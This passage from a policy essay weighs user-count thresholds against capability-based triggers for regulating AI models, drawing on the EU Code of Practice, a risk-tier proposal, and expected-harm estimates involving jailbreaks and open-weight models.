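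Larger services can also afford more, so a rule that would ruin a small company may be a minor expense for a large one. If a yearly audit and risk assessment cost €5 million, that is €5 per user for a service with a million users, but five cents per user for a service with 100 million.

Duties that depend on use would also make companies reassess a model after release. A company usually tests capabilities before launch, when it can only guess how people will use the model. It may later add the model to phones or let it control other software. Reassessing the model at each of these changes would be more useful than doing so at an arbitrary number of users, because each change affects who can reach the model or what an attacker could do with it. The Code of Practice similarly suggests "user access" as one possible trigger for extra tests.

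*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general solution. Companies would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, which depends on who uses a system and under what conditions, as well as on its capabilities. They would choose the safeguards for each tier in advance and repeat the classification from before training until after release.

In the earlier example of 20 would-be attackers, when a universal jailbreak was open for 2 percent of the year, the model added about 12 expected deaths a year if half of the attackers had access and 23 if all of them did. If a stricter tier began at 20 expected deaths a year, wider access alone could move the model into it. A capability threshold would not trigger stricter rules, because the model's abilities would not have changed.

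This proposal's weakness is that it depends on numbers that are often guesses. When an estimate would be too uncertain to use, Caputo and colleagues recommend describing scenarios instead. They expect cyberattacks to be among the easier risks to estimate, because companies already report many incidents and small attacks are likely to give warning of large ones. They also want government institutes to supply information about threats.

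### The case against counting users

A model with few users can still help someone cause a catastrophe. If all 20 of the attackers in the example sign up in the first week, the model has 20 dangerous users whether it has 100,000 other users or 100 million. A law that applied only after a model reached 45 million users would not cover a new model with excellent knowledge of virology and poor safeguards. For this kind of harm, the duties have to apply before release, and capability is a better trigger than the number of users.

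User counts also miss people who run their own copies of open-weight models, and developers don't know how many of them there are. Nobody has to register to use a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, so a criminal group that runs one isn't included in the number of registered users. The Code's broader count would include people who use the model through other companies' products, but developers have no reliable way to count them.

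Agents cause a similar problem on closed services, because someone who runs 1,000 agents counts as one monthly user, just like someone who asks for a recipe once a month. A law could count requests instead, but a company's own automated work would raise the total without adding any danger to the public.

A fixed threshold can also burden products that are popular but harmless. If a law applied the 45 million threshold to every AI product, a translation app with 46 million users would need a yearly audit, while a companion chatbot with 44 million lonely teenage users would not. Companies near the threshold would also have a reason to estimate their user numbers on the low side. The Commission relies on figures that companies report themselves, and services that fall below the threshold can lose their designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

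The burden of a law depends on what it requires. A law that only required a risk assessment would cost the translation app's owner some money, though the assessment might be short. Requiring stricter classifiers would add false positives, which would make the app worse for all 46 million people.

These objections are convincing against a law that considers only the number of users, but much weaker against one that sets minimum duties based on capability and adds more for widely used models. The minimum duties would cover a dangerous model with few users. The added duties could focus on what becomes more urgent as use grows, such as helping people in a crisis and fixing public jailbreaks quickly. The EU's two laws already contain most parts of such a system, but neither requires companies to fix jailbreaks by a deadline that gets shorter as more people use the model.
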